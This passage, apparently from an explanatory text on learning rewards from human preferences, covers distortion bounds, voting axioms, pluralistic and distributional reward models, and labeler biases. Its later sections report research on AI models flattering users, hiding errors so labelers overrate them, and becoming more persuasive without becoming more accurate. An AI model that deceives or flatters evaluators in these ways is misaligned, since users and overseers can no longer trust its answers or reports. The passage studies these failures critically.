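No method can guarantee a distortion of 1 if each user makes only one comparison. Let *k* be 5, and suppose 20% of users value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80% value the special answer at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority nearly always choose the special answer over another, while the majority choose it 38% of the time, so it wins half of its comparisons. Comparisons between two other answers also split evenly, because each user values them equally. All the win rates are therefore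 50%, and they would be the same if any other answer were the special one. No method can identify the special answer from this data, so with many answers it will usually pick a different one, which has an average utility of 0.08 instead of 0.20.

By refining this example, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}},$$

which is about 2.5 when *k* is 5. For large *k*, their results are approximately:

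| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least *k*/2 | At least *k*/2 |
| Nash learning | *k*/2 | *k*/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between *k* and *k*²/4 | Can grow exponentially with *k* |

Nash learning, which seeks a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons, achieves the best possible guarantee. RLHF does worse because it ranks answers partly by how often labelers prefer them to answers that the policy may never generate.

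Suppose *k* is 5 and 97% of users value A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1. The other 3% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. B beats C in 3.6% of comparisons and A beats C in 3.2%, so if nearly all recorded comparisons involve C, the reward model scores B above A. If the reference policy almost never writes C, the KL limit prevents the trained policy from writing it much either. The trained policy then favours B over A, even though B's average utility is 0.03 and A's is 0.19. Comparing A and B directly would have revealed the mistake, since A wins 71% of those comparisons.

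This kind of failure requires the compared answers to differ greatly from those the reference policy writes. In many projects, including the one on happy continuations, labelers compare answers sampled from the reference policy. RLHF's worst-case distortion is then at least about *k*, but Gölz and colleagues leave open how much larger it can be. The bounds describe the worst possible population, so they don't measure how much utility a typical RLHF project loses.

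### Voting axioms

A developer who doubts that utilities can be compared between people can judge a method by its treatment of rankings instead. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test reward fitting against two axioms from the theory of voting:

- *Pareto optimality:* if everyone prefers *a* to *b*, the collective ranking puts *a* above *b*.
- *Pairwise majority consistency:* if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the method returns that ranking, provided that its reward function can express it.

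Ge and colleagues study rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, as in a reward model where only the final layer is trained. They prove that fitting such rewards with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with almost any other convex loss, violates both axioms for some sets of voters. The same few weights determine every score, so changing them to reduce the loss on disputed pairs can reverse the order of a pair everyone agrees on.

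The Pareto failure is less worrying for a flexible reward model because, as Ge and colleagues note, Bradley–Terry satisfies Pareto optimality when it can give each answer any score. The majority axiom still fails, as in the example where the reward model puts B first although a majority prefers A to either rival. Some people would call B the better compromise, because all 100 voters rank it first or second.

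Every voting rule has some such drawback. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) traces modern social choice theory to Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem. With three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective ranking can always meet three conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, it ranks each pair only by how people rank that pair, and it doesn't simply follow one person. Borda count violates the second condition, which is why adding or removing Z can reverse the order of X and Y.

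Ge and colleagues propose a rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, that satisfies both of their axioms. It builds on Copeland's method, which counts how many rivals each answer beats by majority vote. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) satisfies both axioms using a set of linear constraints, and a stricter set also ensures that any answer preferred by a majority to every rival ranks first. Neither method would help the strong minority in the 60/40 example, because majority voting also selects A.

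### One scale by design

Developers who train a single policy for everyone may say they want one scale that represents the whole population. Shirali and colleagues agree that a universal policy can be preferable where a shared notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

This justifies using one scale, but not the particular scale that pooling produces, which depends on which answers are shown and who labels them. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that the demographic mix of labelers and the treatment of disagreement can both change a trained model's behaviour. A developer who wants a representative scale has to choose a rule for combining preferences and then collect the data that rule requires.

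Shirali and colleagues argue that a reward model should learn the average of people's rewards, weighting each person equally. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this too could be dangerous, because a small group with extreme preferences can outweigh everyone else. Learning the average also requires some information about who made each choice.

Knowing which two comparisons came from the same person already helps. If everyone in the 60/40 example had the same 53.6% chance of choosing A, a random person judging the pair twice would choose A both times 29% of the time. With the two opposed groups, that rises to 47%. The difference shows how much people's preferences vary, and Shirali and colleagues use this variance to make an approximate correction to DPO's loss. Nobody has to judge the same pair twice, because a model can estimate the figure from two different comparisons by each person.

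An exact method uses a panel with a labeler of every type and keeps only the unanimous verdicts. In the 60/40 example, a panel would have three people from the majority and two from the minority. The probability that all five choose A is 0.00022, and the probability that all five choose B is 0.00163. Among unanimous verdicts, the log odds of A over B are therefore −2, which is five times the average gap of −0.4 and correctly favours B. But only about one panel in 540 is unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every loss that trains the policy directly and finds the right optimum must discard the split verdicts.

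A test of the unanimous-verdict method used an existing dataset, relabeled by three simulated types of labeler who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for policies trained with DPO. The program kept sampling each panel until its members agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

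### Written standards

Another way to defend premise 3 is to ask labelers which answer better meets a written standard, rather than which one they like. People with different tastes can then share a scale, and any remaining disagreement counts as error. Under this assumption, it makes sense to combine several labels into one "gold standard" label. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) cites a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene as a classic example of this approach, and notes that such methods can produce good data from non-experts by modelling each labeler's reliability.

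Some evidence suggests that standards help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, reports that in early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led the models to learn irrelevant cues such as text format. Writing down what each preference was about made labels from language models more accurate and helped to avoid conflicting pairs. The paper also reports that clear annotation protocols improved its reward models on every benchmark. These results show that consistent data are easier to learn from, but not that the standard matches what users want.

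Instructions don't remove all disagreement, as the low agreement rates in Ziegler and colleagues' project show. A standard can't settle every case in advance. Someone still has to decide whether the answer to the necklace question should be 53 words or 356, and if the standard specifies the length, every labeler has to apply its writer's preference. High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right either, since labelers can all make the same mistake.

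### Personalised rewards and mixtures

Developers can also drop premise 3 and keep people's scores separate. The possible designs need different data:

| Design | What it learns | Data required |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | A score for each person or known type | Many comparisons from each identified person or type |
| Mixture | Several unknown types and how common they are | Linked comparisons from each person, or choices among three or more answers |
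| Distributional | A range of scores for each answer | Ideally, several labelers per prompt |

Personalised rewards apply Bradley–Terry to one person or type of person at a time. Most public datasets contain too little data from each person for this. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset in which the median labeler completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in the earlier PRISM dataset. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. The researchers deliberately made the candidate answers differ, because a language model's usual answers are so alike that labelers have little chance to express different preferences.

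Shirali and colleagues suggest averaging personalised rewards when a developer needs a single policy. The developer relabels the comparisons using the average reward, then trains the policy on the new labels with DPO. This uses all the data, including disagreements, but it requires training and storing a reward model for each type.

Fitting a mixture model requires inferring the types of labeler from their choices. The usual procedure, expectation–maximisation, alternates between estimating which type each labeler belongs to and fitting a score or policy for each type. Comparisons that don't identify the labeler may not contain enough information to infer the types, however many the developer collects.

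Two populations with different preferences can produce the same pairwise results for answers A, B and C. In a polarised population, half the people rank A over B over C, and the other half rank them in the opposite order. In a mixed population, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so pairwise comparisons can't distinguish them unless they are linked by person. With linked comparisons, everyone in the polarised population who chooses A over B also chooses B over C, while only a third of those who choose A over B in the mixed population do. Asking people to choose the best of all three also distinguishes the populations, because nobody in the polarised population picks B, while a third of the mixed population does.

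Three papers make the same point more generally. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) assumes normally distributed utilities and proves that pairwise comparisons can never reveal correlations between them, such as whether people who like A tend to dislike B. It argues for best-of-three choices instead. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that no estimator can use anonymous forced choices to distinguish lasting disagreement from random picks by people with no preference. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports similar limits for DPO and suggests richer feedback, such as a third response besides the two answers.

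### Distributional reward models

A distributional reward model gives each answer a range of scores. In one version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model outputs a mean *m* and a standard deviation *s* for each answer, and the predicted probability of choosing *a* over *b* is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_a-m_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

which is Thurstone's formula with a separate spread for each answer. A controversial answer should get a large *s*. The formula treats the two scores as independent, so it can't represent the fact that people who like one answer tend to dislike the other. Another version, called categorical, gives a probability to each of several fixed score levels.

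Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on a dataset with two sets of comparisons. Labelers chose the more helpful answer in one set and the less harmful answer in the other, but the reward model's input didn't indicate which instruction applied. In the first version, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness set and 77% for the harmlessness set. This fell to 53% for the combined data, so the method had detected the conflict between the two instructions.

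They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, they checked whether the reward model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one. A "cautious" score uses the 1st percentile of an answer's score distribution instead of the average.

| Reward model trained on both sets | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
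|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from using the cautious score, since both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when they used averages. This experiment involved a conflict between two instructions, so it provides only indirect evidence about disagreement between people.

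Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary Bradley–Terry models predicted similar score gaps for diverging pairs and for pairs on which labelers agreed, even when the models were trained on every individual label instead of the majority's choice. Their distributional models distinguished the two kinds of pair better, improving AUROC by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Reinforcement learning still needs one number for each answer, so detecting disagreement doesn't settle what the policy should write. Using the average hides the disagreement, while a cautious score lets a few strong critics rule out an answer that most people like. Giving critics that much influence may be appropriate when the answer contains instructions for building a weapon, but it makes little sense when people only disagree about how long an answer about necklaces should be.

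## Whether the chosen answer is the better one

Labelers can agree with one another and repeat their own choices perfectly, yet still pick the worse answer. More comparisons of the same kind won't reveal the mistake, so Premise 4, that the chosen answer is the better one for the purpose, needs evidence from outside the dataset.

### Four standards for a better answer

Suppose someone who has lost money at roulette asks a chatbot how to win it back. One answer recommends doubling the bet after every loss and wrongly calls this safe. Another explains the odds correctly and says which bets lose money most slowly. A third suggests stopping and gives a helpline number.

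The gambler may well choose the first answer. If they knew how quickly a losing streak makes doubling unaffordable, they would choose the second, because they still want to play. The third may be best for them. A hired labeler would follow written instructions and could choose any of the three, depending on how those instructions rank obedience, accuracy and the user's wellbeing.

There are four separate standards here: what a person chooses, what they would choose if informed, what is good for them, and what the instructions require. A comparison records only the first. Testing premise 4 requires deciding which of the other three the choice is supposed to indicate.

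### Sen on choice and preference

Revealed preference theory, one school of economics, avoids the problem by defining preference in terms of choice. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that a preference ordering, in this theory, is only a formal way of representing choices. Whatever someone consistently chooses is what they prefer, regardless of their reasons.

The economist Amartya Sen attacked this view, and Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, sums up the objection as "choice ≠ preference". Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. If both follow a moral rule against confessing, they end up better off by their own preferences than if both had acted on those preferences. An observer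 who inferred their preferences from their refusal to confess would be wrong.

Labelers also follow rules. In the story task, they marked down sexually explicit text because the instructions told them to, so their choices don't show whether they disliked it. This is fine if the developer wants the standard set by the instructions, but calling the result a record of what people like is misleading.

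Choices also depend on beliefs. A labeler who picks an answer with the wrong drug dose because they think it is correct has not shown a preference for wrong doses. Economists can often ignore the difference between what people choose and what they prefer, because shoppers usually know roughly what they are buying and experience the results. A labeler never takes the drug, so a mistaken choice does not harm them and they may never learn of it.

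### The argument against preferences as the target

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and instead rely heavily on preferences. A 2026 brief from the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) at the Technical University of Munich similarly describes most widely deployed systems as based on the assumption that following people's preferences also means following their values.

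*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case against this assumption. Its argument has several steps, and one can accept some without the others.

*Preferences come from reasons.* People choose between two options by applying values such as honesty or helpfulness, but the preference doesn't show which value decided it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a model of preferences without the values behind them is unlikely to predict choices the person would endorse among new options. One objection is that a reward model is trained on the text as well as the choice, so it may learn to recognise accuracy if people choose accurate answers across thousands of prompts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that language models seem to learn much of the meaning of evaluative words, but they doubt that choices alone provide enough information.

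Expected utility theory is about how people should pursue their preferences. It requires those preferences to be consistent but doesn't determine which ones are acceptable. This is hard to dispute, since the theory was never meant to judge people's aims. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also claim that a rational agent can leave some options unranked. Critics reply that an agent able to commit itself to future choices would do better by ranking them. Who is right makes little difference to whether labelers pick good answers.

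*Preferences change.* People learn, reflect, and adapt to what is available to them. A system could aim for what a person would want if they knew more, which would deal with mistakes such as the gambler's belief about doubling. That aim would not settle what to do when someone's wants have adapted to an addictive or oppressive environment, because the new preferences may be no better informed than the old ones. Changing preferences matter less when a labeler judges one answer than when someone uses an assistant for years, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that treating preferences as static is reasonable over short periods.

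Most labels are judgments of an answer against a standard, not preferences. Developers ask labelers how well an answer follows the instructions, or whether it is harmful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments, rather than judgments of what is good overall or good for the user. They conclude that the comparisons are evidence about a standard, and that developers should aim for the standard itself. The standard should suit the system's role, and the people the system affects should agree on it. A good assistant, for example, would admit uncertainty about what the user wants, leave hard personal choices to the user and refuse to harm others.

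This account is a good description of how labeling works, but it still depends on a version of premise 4, because labelers can misapply a standard just as they can misjudge their own interests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves point out that if most labelers don't notice antisemitic tropes or sexually demeaning images, they will mark harmful material as harmless, and a system trained on their verdicts will almost certainly do harm.

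Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still consider reward learning appropriate for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another, such as planning a trip or weighing correctness against length in maths homework. Their objection is strongest for general assistants, where a judgment about one kind of answer has to guide many other kinds of behaviour.

### Summaries that labelers preferred to human writing

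Ziegler and colleagues found an early case of labelers rewarding something the researchers hadn't intended. Besides the story task, they trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human labels for each source. They had three labelers compare summaries of 1,024 texts from each and took the majority verdict.

| | Reddit posts (TL;DR) | News (CNN/Daily Mail) |
|---|---|---|
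| How often the trained policy copied whole sentences | 71% | 98% |
| Trained policy preferred to the human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text preferred to the human-written summary | 97% | 89% |
| Trained policy preferred to the first three sentences | 45% | 40% |

Labelers preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones by a wide margin, but they liked the policy's summaries slightly less than those of a program that only copied the opening sentences. The policy varied what it copied. Its summaries began with the first three words of a Reddit post 28.3% of the time overall, but only 0.2% of the time when the post began with a greeting or filler word such as "hi" or "so". Training may not have caused this, since the original language model also skipped such openings.

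Ziegler and colleagues offer two readings. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labelers to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but didn't mention copying. The researchers checked two sets of 30 summaries from each policy. They found 26 and 29 of the trained policy's summaries accurate, compared with 11 and 20 for a policy that had first learned from human-written summaries and copied far less. On this reading, labelers followed their instructions, but the instructions were incomplete.

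The second explanation is that labelers used copying as a shortcut. They could check a copied sentence against the source in seconds, but checking a paraphrase meant understanding both texts. Ziegler and colleagues turn to this explanation because the first doesn't explain why the human-written summaries did poorly. They describe a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what labelers evaluated, and say they missed it because collecting labels continuously during training made quality control harder.

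Both explanations fit the results, and both probably contributed. The accuracy check covered only the models' summaries, so some human-written ones may also have contained claims the source didn't support. The Reddit summaries, for example, may have included details that were never in the post or were in the part the researchers cut off.

The final comparisons could not have exposed the problem, because labelers from the same company made them under the same instructions as in training. Ziegler and colleagues warn that such a test shows only that training fitted the model to the labelers' judgments. They published samples of the summaries so readers could judge for themselves.

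### Length, flattery and confidence

Other easily noticed features can sway labelers. Lambert warns that subtle biases in the data pass into the model, and that optimizing heavily for the reward amplifies them. Suppose every extra 100 words adds 0.3 to the log odds of being chosen, whatever the words say, while correcting a factual error adds 1. The policy then gains more reward from 400 words of padding, which add 1.2, than from correcting the error.

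*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that training policies on a reward that measured only length reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF brought over the starting policy. Favoring longer answers is not always a bias, since a longer answer may be more complete. But a reward that ignores content gives padding the same score as explanation of the same length, so the measured improvement was weak evidence of better content.

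Flattery includes agreeing with users when they are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) analysed an existing set of human comparisons and found that agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which answer labelers chose. In a separate test, people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a misconception to one that corrected it.

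People can miss errors in answers that sound confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertive answers sounded and found that this changed how many factual errors people reported. Asking labelers to mark errors instead of choosing a favourite therefore doesn't fully remove the effect of assertive wording.

More recent measurements suggest that reward models can be more biased than people. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differed in length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Reward models and model judges favoured the answer with more of the feature in over 60% of cases, and their choices differed from people's about 40% of the time. On average across the five features, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12) but positively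 with a strong reward model's choices (0.36). A flattering policy therefore doesn't prove that labelers like flattery, since the reward model may have exaggerated a pattern in its training data.

Users may be easier to flatter than hired labelers, who usually judge answers to other people's questions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the updated model was excessively flattering. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the influence of the main reward, which had limited flattery.

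### The dispute over misleading evaluators

If persuasive errors earn reward, training could make a policy more persuasive without making it more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) claimed to have found this effect in a standard setup. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In another, it wrote programs. Human evaluators had a few minutes to decide whether each output was correct. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1% on the reading task and 18.3% on the programming task.

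Researchers who later tried to build on the code found serious problems with the reading task. The program cut each story off after 482 tokens, although the model could process 4,096. The researchers used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained the answers, and most failed the check. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, with no part of the story. Neither network could reliably identify the right option, so the policy had little to learn except how to sound convincing. In the researchers' own runs, trained policies answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

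The critics then repeated the training with a newer model that could read more text, gave both networks the full story and had the policy reason before answering. Reward and accuracy now rose together. When they reintroduced the missing text problem in this setup, accuracy was substantially lower, but it no longer fell as reward rose. The newer model or the added reasoning must therefore also have made a difference.

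Wen and colleagues replied that many training programs shorten texts, and that they withheld the story to imitate evaluators who have no time to read it. They still maintain that the misleading behaviour was unintended. The critics object that the paper never mentioned these choices and presented its setup as ordinary practice.

The criticism is limited too, because the critics reran only one version of the reading task and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They found that about 30% of the programming task's problem descriptions had been cut short, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of that task's effect. They also accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people. The original result is therefore better evidence of what happens when the judge can't check an answer than of how often ordinary RLHF produces deception.

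### Labelers who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case where labelers see only some of what the system did, form beliefs about the rest, and choose the behaviour with the higher expected reward given those beliefs. A reward model fitted to these choices learns how good the behaviour looks to the labelers.

Let *J* be a policy's true average reward and *J*_obs the average reward that labelers believe it earns. Labelers overestimate some outcomes and underestimate others, so

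$$J_{\text{obs}}=J+O-U,$$

where *O* is the average overestimate and *U* the average underestimate. Suppose training finds the policy with the highest *J*_obs, and its true reward is lower than that of the best policy. It looks at least as good as the best policy despite being worse, so its *O* − *U* must be larger. Either labelers overestimate it more or they underestimate it less.

Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation. Suppose a system installs software, a success is worth 1, and labelers see only the text on the screen. One method succeeds 60% of the time and displays any errors, so labelers rate it 0.6 on average. Another succeeds 50% of the time but hides any errors. If labelers assume a screen without errors means success 80% of the time, they rate this method 0.8, and training favours it.

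The second result is overjustification, in which the policy gives up real quality to make its success visible. Suppose a quiet method always succeeds, but labelers are unsure whether it worked and rate it 0.7. A second method also always succeeds but prints pages of reassuring checks, which annoy users and lower its true value to 0.9. Labelers can see that it worked and rate it 0.9, so training selects the method that users would like less. Neither result requires an intent to deceive.

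A developer who knows what labelers can see and how they form beliefs can model both when fitting the reward. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the true reward, but in other cases different rewards fit the choices equally well. In practice, the developer would have to learn the labelers' beliefs, which the comparisons don't record.

### Reward obtained or opportunity missed

Even labelers who see everything may judge by a different standard from the one the formula assumes. Bradley–Terry assumes that a choice between two clips of behaviour depends on the reward collected in each. *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people instead compare regret, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best available.

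Suppose that in one clip, a player who could have won 10 points wanders about and collects 2. In another, a player in a poor position plays perfectly and collects the only point available. The first clip has the higher reward, but its regret is 8 and the second clip's is 0. Someone judging skill would choose the second clip, and a reward model trained as if that choice were a comparison of rewards would wrongly give the second clip the higher reward.

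Knox and colleagues collected human choices in a simple delivery game and found that regret predicted them better than reward did. They also proved that, under idealised conditions, choices based on regret always contain enough information to recover a reward function that produces the right optimal behaviour, whereas choices based on the reward within a clip sometimes don't.

Judging by reward and judging by regret lead to the same choice when labelers compare two complete answers to one prompt. An answer's regret is the best possible reward for the prompt minus the answer's reward, and the best possible reward is the same for both answers, so it cancels. The two can differ when labelers compare parts of a longer conversation or task. A clarifying question gives the user nothing immediately but may be the best move available, in which case a labeler judging by regret would choose it over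 a hasty answer.

### Whether judging is easier than writing

Lambert gives the usual defence of comparisons, which is that people and models can reliably tell which of two answers is better "long before they can write the better one". His examples include choosing the better poem, the clearer explanation or the kinder tone. In these cases, the reader's reaction is much of what the developer wants to know, and the reader can see everything needed to judge.

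The defence also holds when checking is easy, as when a labeler can run a short program to see whether it works. It is weaker when checking takes as much knowledge as writing. Someone who doesn't know the correct dose can't reliably choose between two doses, and someone who hasn't read an article can't judge whether a summary of it is accurate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the related point that judging a research paper's novelty requires knowing the earlier work in its field.

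A judge can also pick the better answer without judging well, because a guess between two answers is right half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured this in model judges that write a critique before choosing. In one example, a judge preferred the better of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution, but praised its structure and called both answers factually correct. A human critic had rejected the worse answer for historical inaccuracies.

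To measure how often judges made the right choice for the wrong reasons, the researchers compared the judges' critiques with human critiques of the same answers. The critique was flawed for 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of a smaller specialised judge's. These figures may be somewhat too high, since a judge can have a good reason that the human critic didn't mention. In mathematics, right answers rarely came from wrong reasoning, because there are many more ways to be wrong than in a choice between two answers. It is unknown whether human labelers do any better than the judges, because most preference datasets record only the choice.

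### Better labels and their limits

*Better-informed labelers* bring choices closer to informed preferences. Developers can hire experts, give labelers more time, or provide sources and tools for checking. For judgments of harm, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing labelers from the groups most directly affected, who tend to know more about the effects. In 2020, OpenAI researchers followed up the summarising project by collecting labels in batches and supervising labelers more closely, and the new policies did much better. The researchers also used larger models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better labels. More information would help the gambler see that doubling is unsafe, but it would not make them choose the helpline.

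With *explicit criteria*, labelers judge answers by a stated standard instead of their own preference. For instance, OpenAI gave InstructGPT's labelers pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were. Lambert points out that outsiders can't check whether commercial models reflect such instructions, because the companies keep most of the process private.

A program can check some criteria without a human labeler. Lambert describes prompting a model twice, once with a requirement such as "respond in all lowercase" and once without it, then recording the answer that meets the requirement as the winner. Because a program can verify the result, the label is almost always correct for that criterion, but it doesn't show whether the lowercase answer is good in other ways.

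Asking labelers for their reasons lets researchers check whether they applied the intended criteria. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained model judges with rewards for choosing correctly and for matching the main points of human critiques. These judges chose more accurately than judges trained on choices alone. Because human critiques are expensive, the researchers also trained a network to predict the critique reward for comparisons that had no human critique. They report results comparable to those from using human critiques for every comparison.

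*Corrections for known biases* change the data or the score after labelers have chosen. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features and added artificial pairs to teach reward models not to favour them. The models' disagreement with human choices fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their average excess preference for the features fell from 20.5% to 10.0%. Performance on a general benchmark changed little.

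Such corrections work only for biases already identified, and they can remove something people value. Suppose the thorough answers in a dataset are usually 200 words longer than the superficial ones. A correction that subtracts the whole effect of length would also subtract part of the reward for thoroughness. Separating the effects of length and thoroughness requires pairs in which the longer answer is no more thorough, and a judge who can recognize that it isn't.

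## What a fixed classifier assumes about what people want

Comparisons cost money to collect, and labelers sometimes choose the worse answer. A developer can avoid collecting them by taking the reward from an existing classifier trained on single texts, each labeled something like "positive" or "negative". The classifier stays unchanged while the policy trains.

Let *z* be 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one, and let *p* be the classifier's probability of "positive". The training loss for each text is

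$$-z\log p-(1-z)\log(1-p).$$

The fixed classifier reward is *p* itself or a function that rises with *p*, such as the log odds. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert describes the same loss for outcome reward models, which learn from answers marked correct or incorrect, and notes that this training needs no pairs.

| | Reward model from comparisons | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| One training record | Two answers and a choice | One text and a label |
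| What it learns to predict | The chance that one answer beats another | The chance that a text carries the label |
| Meaning of a score of 0 | None | An even chance of the label (for log odds) |

The two kinds of score are closely related. Let *s* be a text's log odds, and suppose that exactly one of texts A and B is positive. If the two labels are otherwise independent, the chance that A is the positive one is

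$$\frac{p_A(1-p_B)}{p_A(1-p_B)+p_B(1-p_A)}=\sigma(s_A-s_B),$$

which is the Bradley–Terry formula. With *p* at 90% for A and 50% for B, the chance is 90%. A classifier's log odds are therefore Bradley–Terry scores for one narrow question, namely which of two texts is the positive one. They are a good reward only if people would ask that question about the policy's answers.

The zero point of the classifier's scores depends on the mix of texts in its training data. Ziegler and colleagues trained theirs on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. If 80% of the reviews had been positive, every score would have been about 1.4 higher, because the starting odds would have been 4 to 1 instead of even. They had to choose the zero point for their reward model, so they rescaled its scores to give the reference policy's continuations an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They could then give a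 fixed reward of −1, one standard deviation below average, as a penalty to any continuation that didn't end a sentence in the right place.

A meaningful zero lets a developer filter out every text that the classifier rates as more likely negative than positive, but it does not affect the optimal policy.

### Probability, log probability and log odds

The same classifier can supply different rewards. Raising the classifier's probability *p* from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.009 to a reward equal to *p* or log *p*, but 2.3 to a reward equal to the log odds. All three rewards rank texts identically but lead to different policies.

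*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula for the optimal policy as an update of beliefs. The reference policy is the starting belief about what to write, and exp(reward/β) is the evidence. With log *p* as the reward and β at 1, the update multiplies each continuation's probability by *p*. This gives the same distribution as sampling from the reference policy and keeping each continuation with probability *p*. With log odds as the reward, the multiplier is *p*/(1 − *p*), which has no upper limit.

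Suppose the reference policy writes a neutral continuation 90% of the time, a cheerful one 9% and a gushing one 1%, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 50%, 99% and 99.9%. With β at 1, the optimal policies are:

| Reward | Neutral | Cheerful | Gushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 84.6% | 13.8% | 1.5% |
| log *p* | 82.0% | 16.2% | 1.8% |
| Log odds | 4.5% | 45.0% | 50.5% |

Weakening the KL penalty doesn't make the first reward behave like the third. With *p* as the reward and β at 0.1, the optimal policy writes the cheerful continuation 84% of the time and the gushing one only 10%. The two get almost the same reward under *p*, whereas under log odds the last fraction of a percent of probability adds a lot to the reward.

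Hugging Face's tutorial *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews* uses a fourth version. Its classifier of film reviews has a "negative" output and a "positive" output, and the reward is the "positive" output alone. For "this movie was really good!!" the outputs are −2.29 and 2.56. Their difference, 4.85, is the log odds that the review is positive, which corresponds to a probability of 99.2%. Adding 1 to both outputs would raise the reward by 1 but leave this probability unchanged. Two texts with the same probability of being positive can therefore receive different rewards, and a reward of zero doesn't correspond to a fixed probability, whereas log odds of zero always mean 50%.

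### A scene that should stay sad

Suppose a novel excerpt ends with a woman sitting beside her dying father, and the policy must write the next sentence. Using a sentiment classifier as the reward relies on four assumptions, each of which is questionable in this scene.

The developer has already decided that continuations should be positive, and nothing in the classifier's score can show that a deathbed scene needs something else. Comparisons don't automatically solve this problem. Ziegler and colleagues told labelers to choose the most positive and happy continuation, so a labeler who followed the instructions would also have chosen a cheerful deathbed. But a developer can instead ask labelers to choose the better continuation. Labelers might then prefer joy at a wedding and grief at a deathbed, and a reward model could learn the difference without anyone writing it down. A sentiment classifier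 can't learn this from its labels, because they record only the sentiment of the text.

Using a fixed classifier assumes that its labels mean the same thing in the new task. In a product review, "positive" means that the writer liked the product. In a story, it could refer to the characters' moods, the events or the narrator's tone. For example, a reviewer who cried throughout a film may be recommending it, but a character crying at a bedside is sad. The samples that Ziegler and colleagues published suggest that the policy trained with the classifier learned the reviewer's meaning. In a tense scene in a hall, it had a character say "I love this. I love this whole room." After an excerpt that mentioned a great story about a local politician, one of its continuations recommended reading the story again. The policy trained on human choices instead wrote about people smiling at one another. These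 examples come from only three excerpts, so they don't show how common the problem was.

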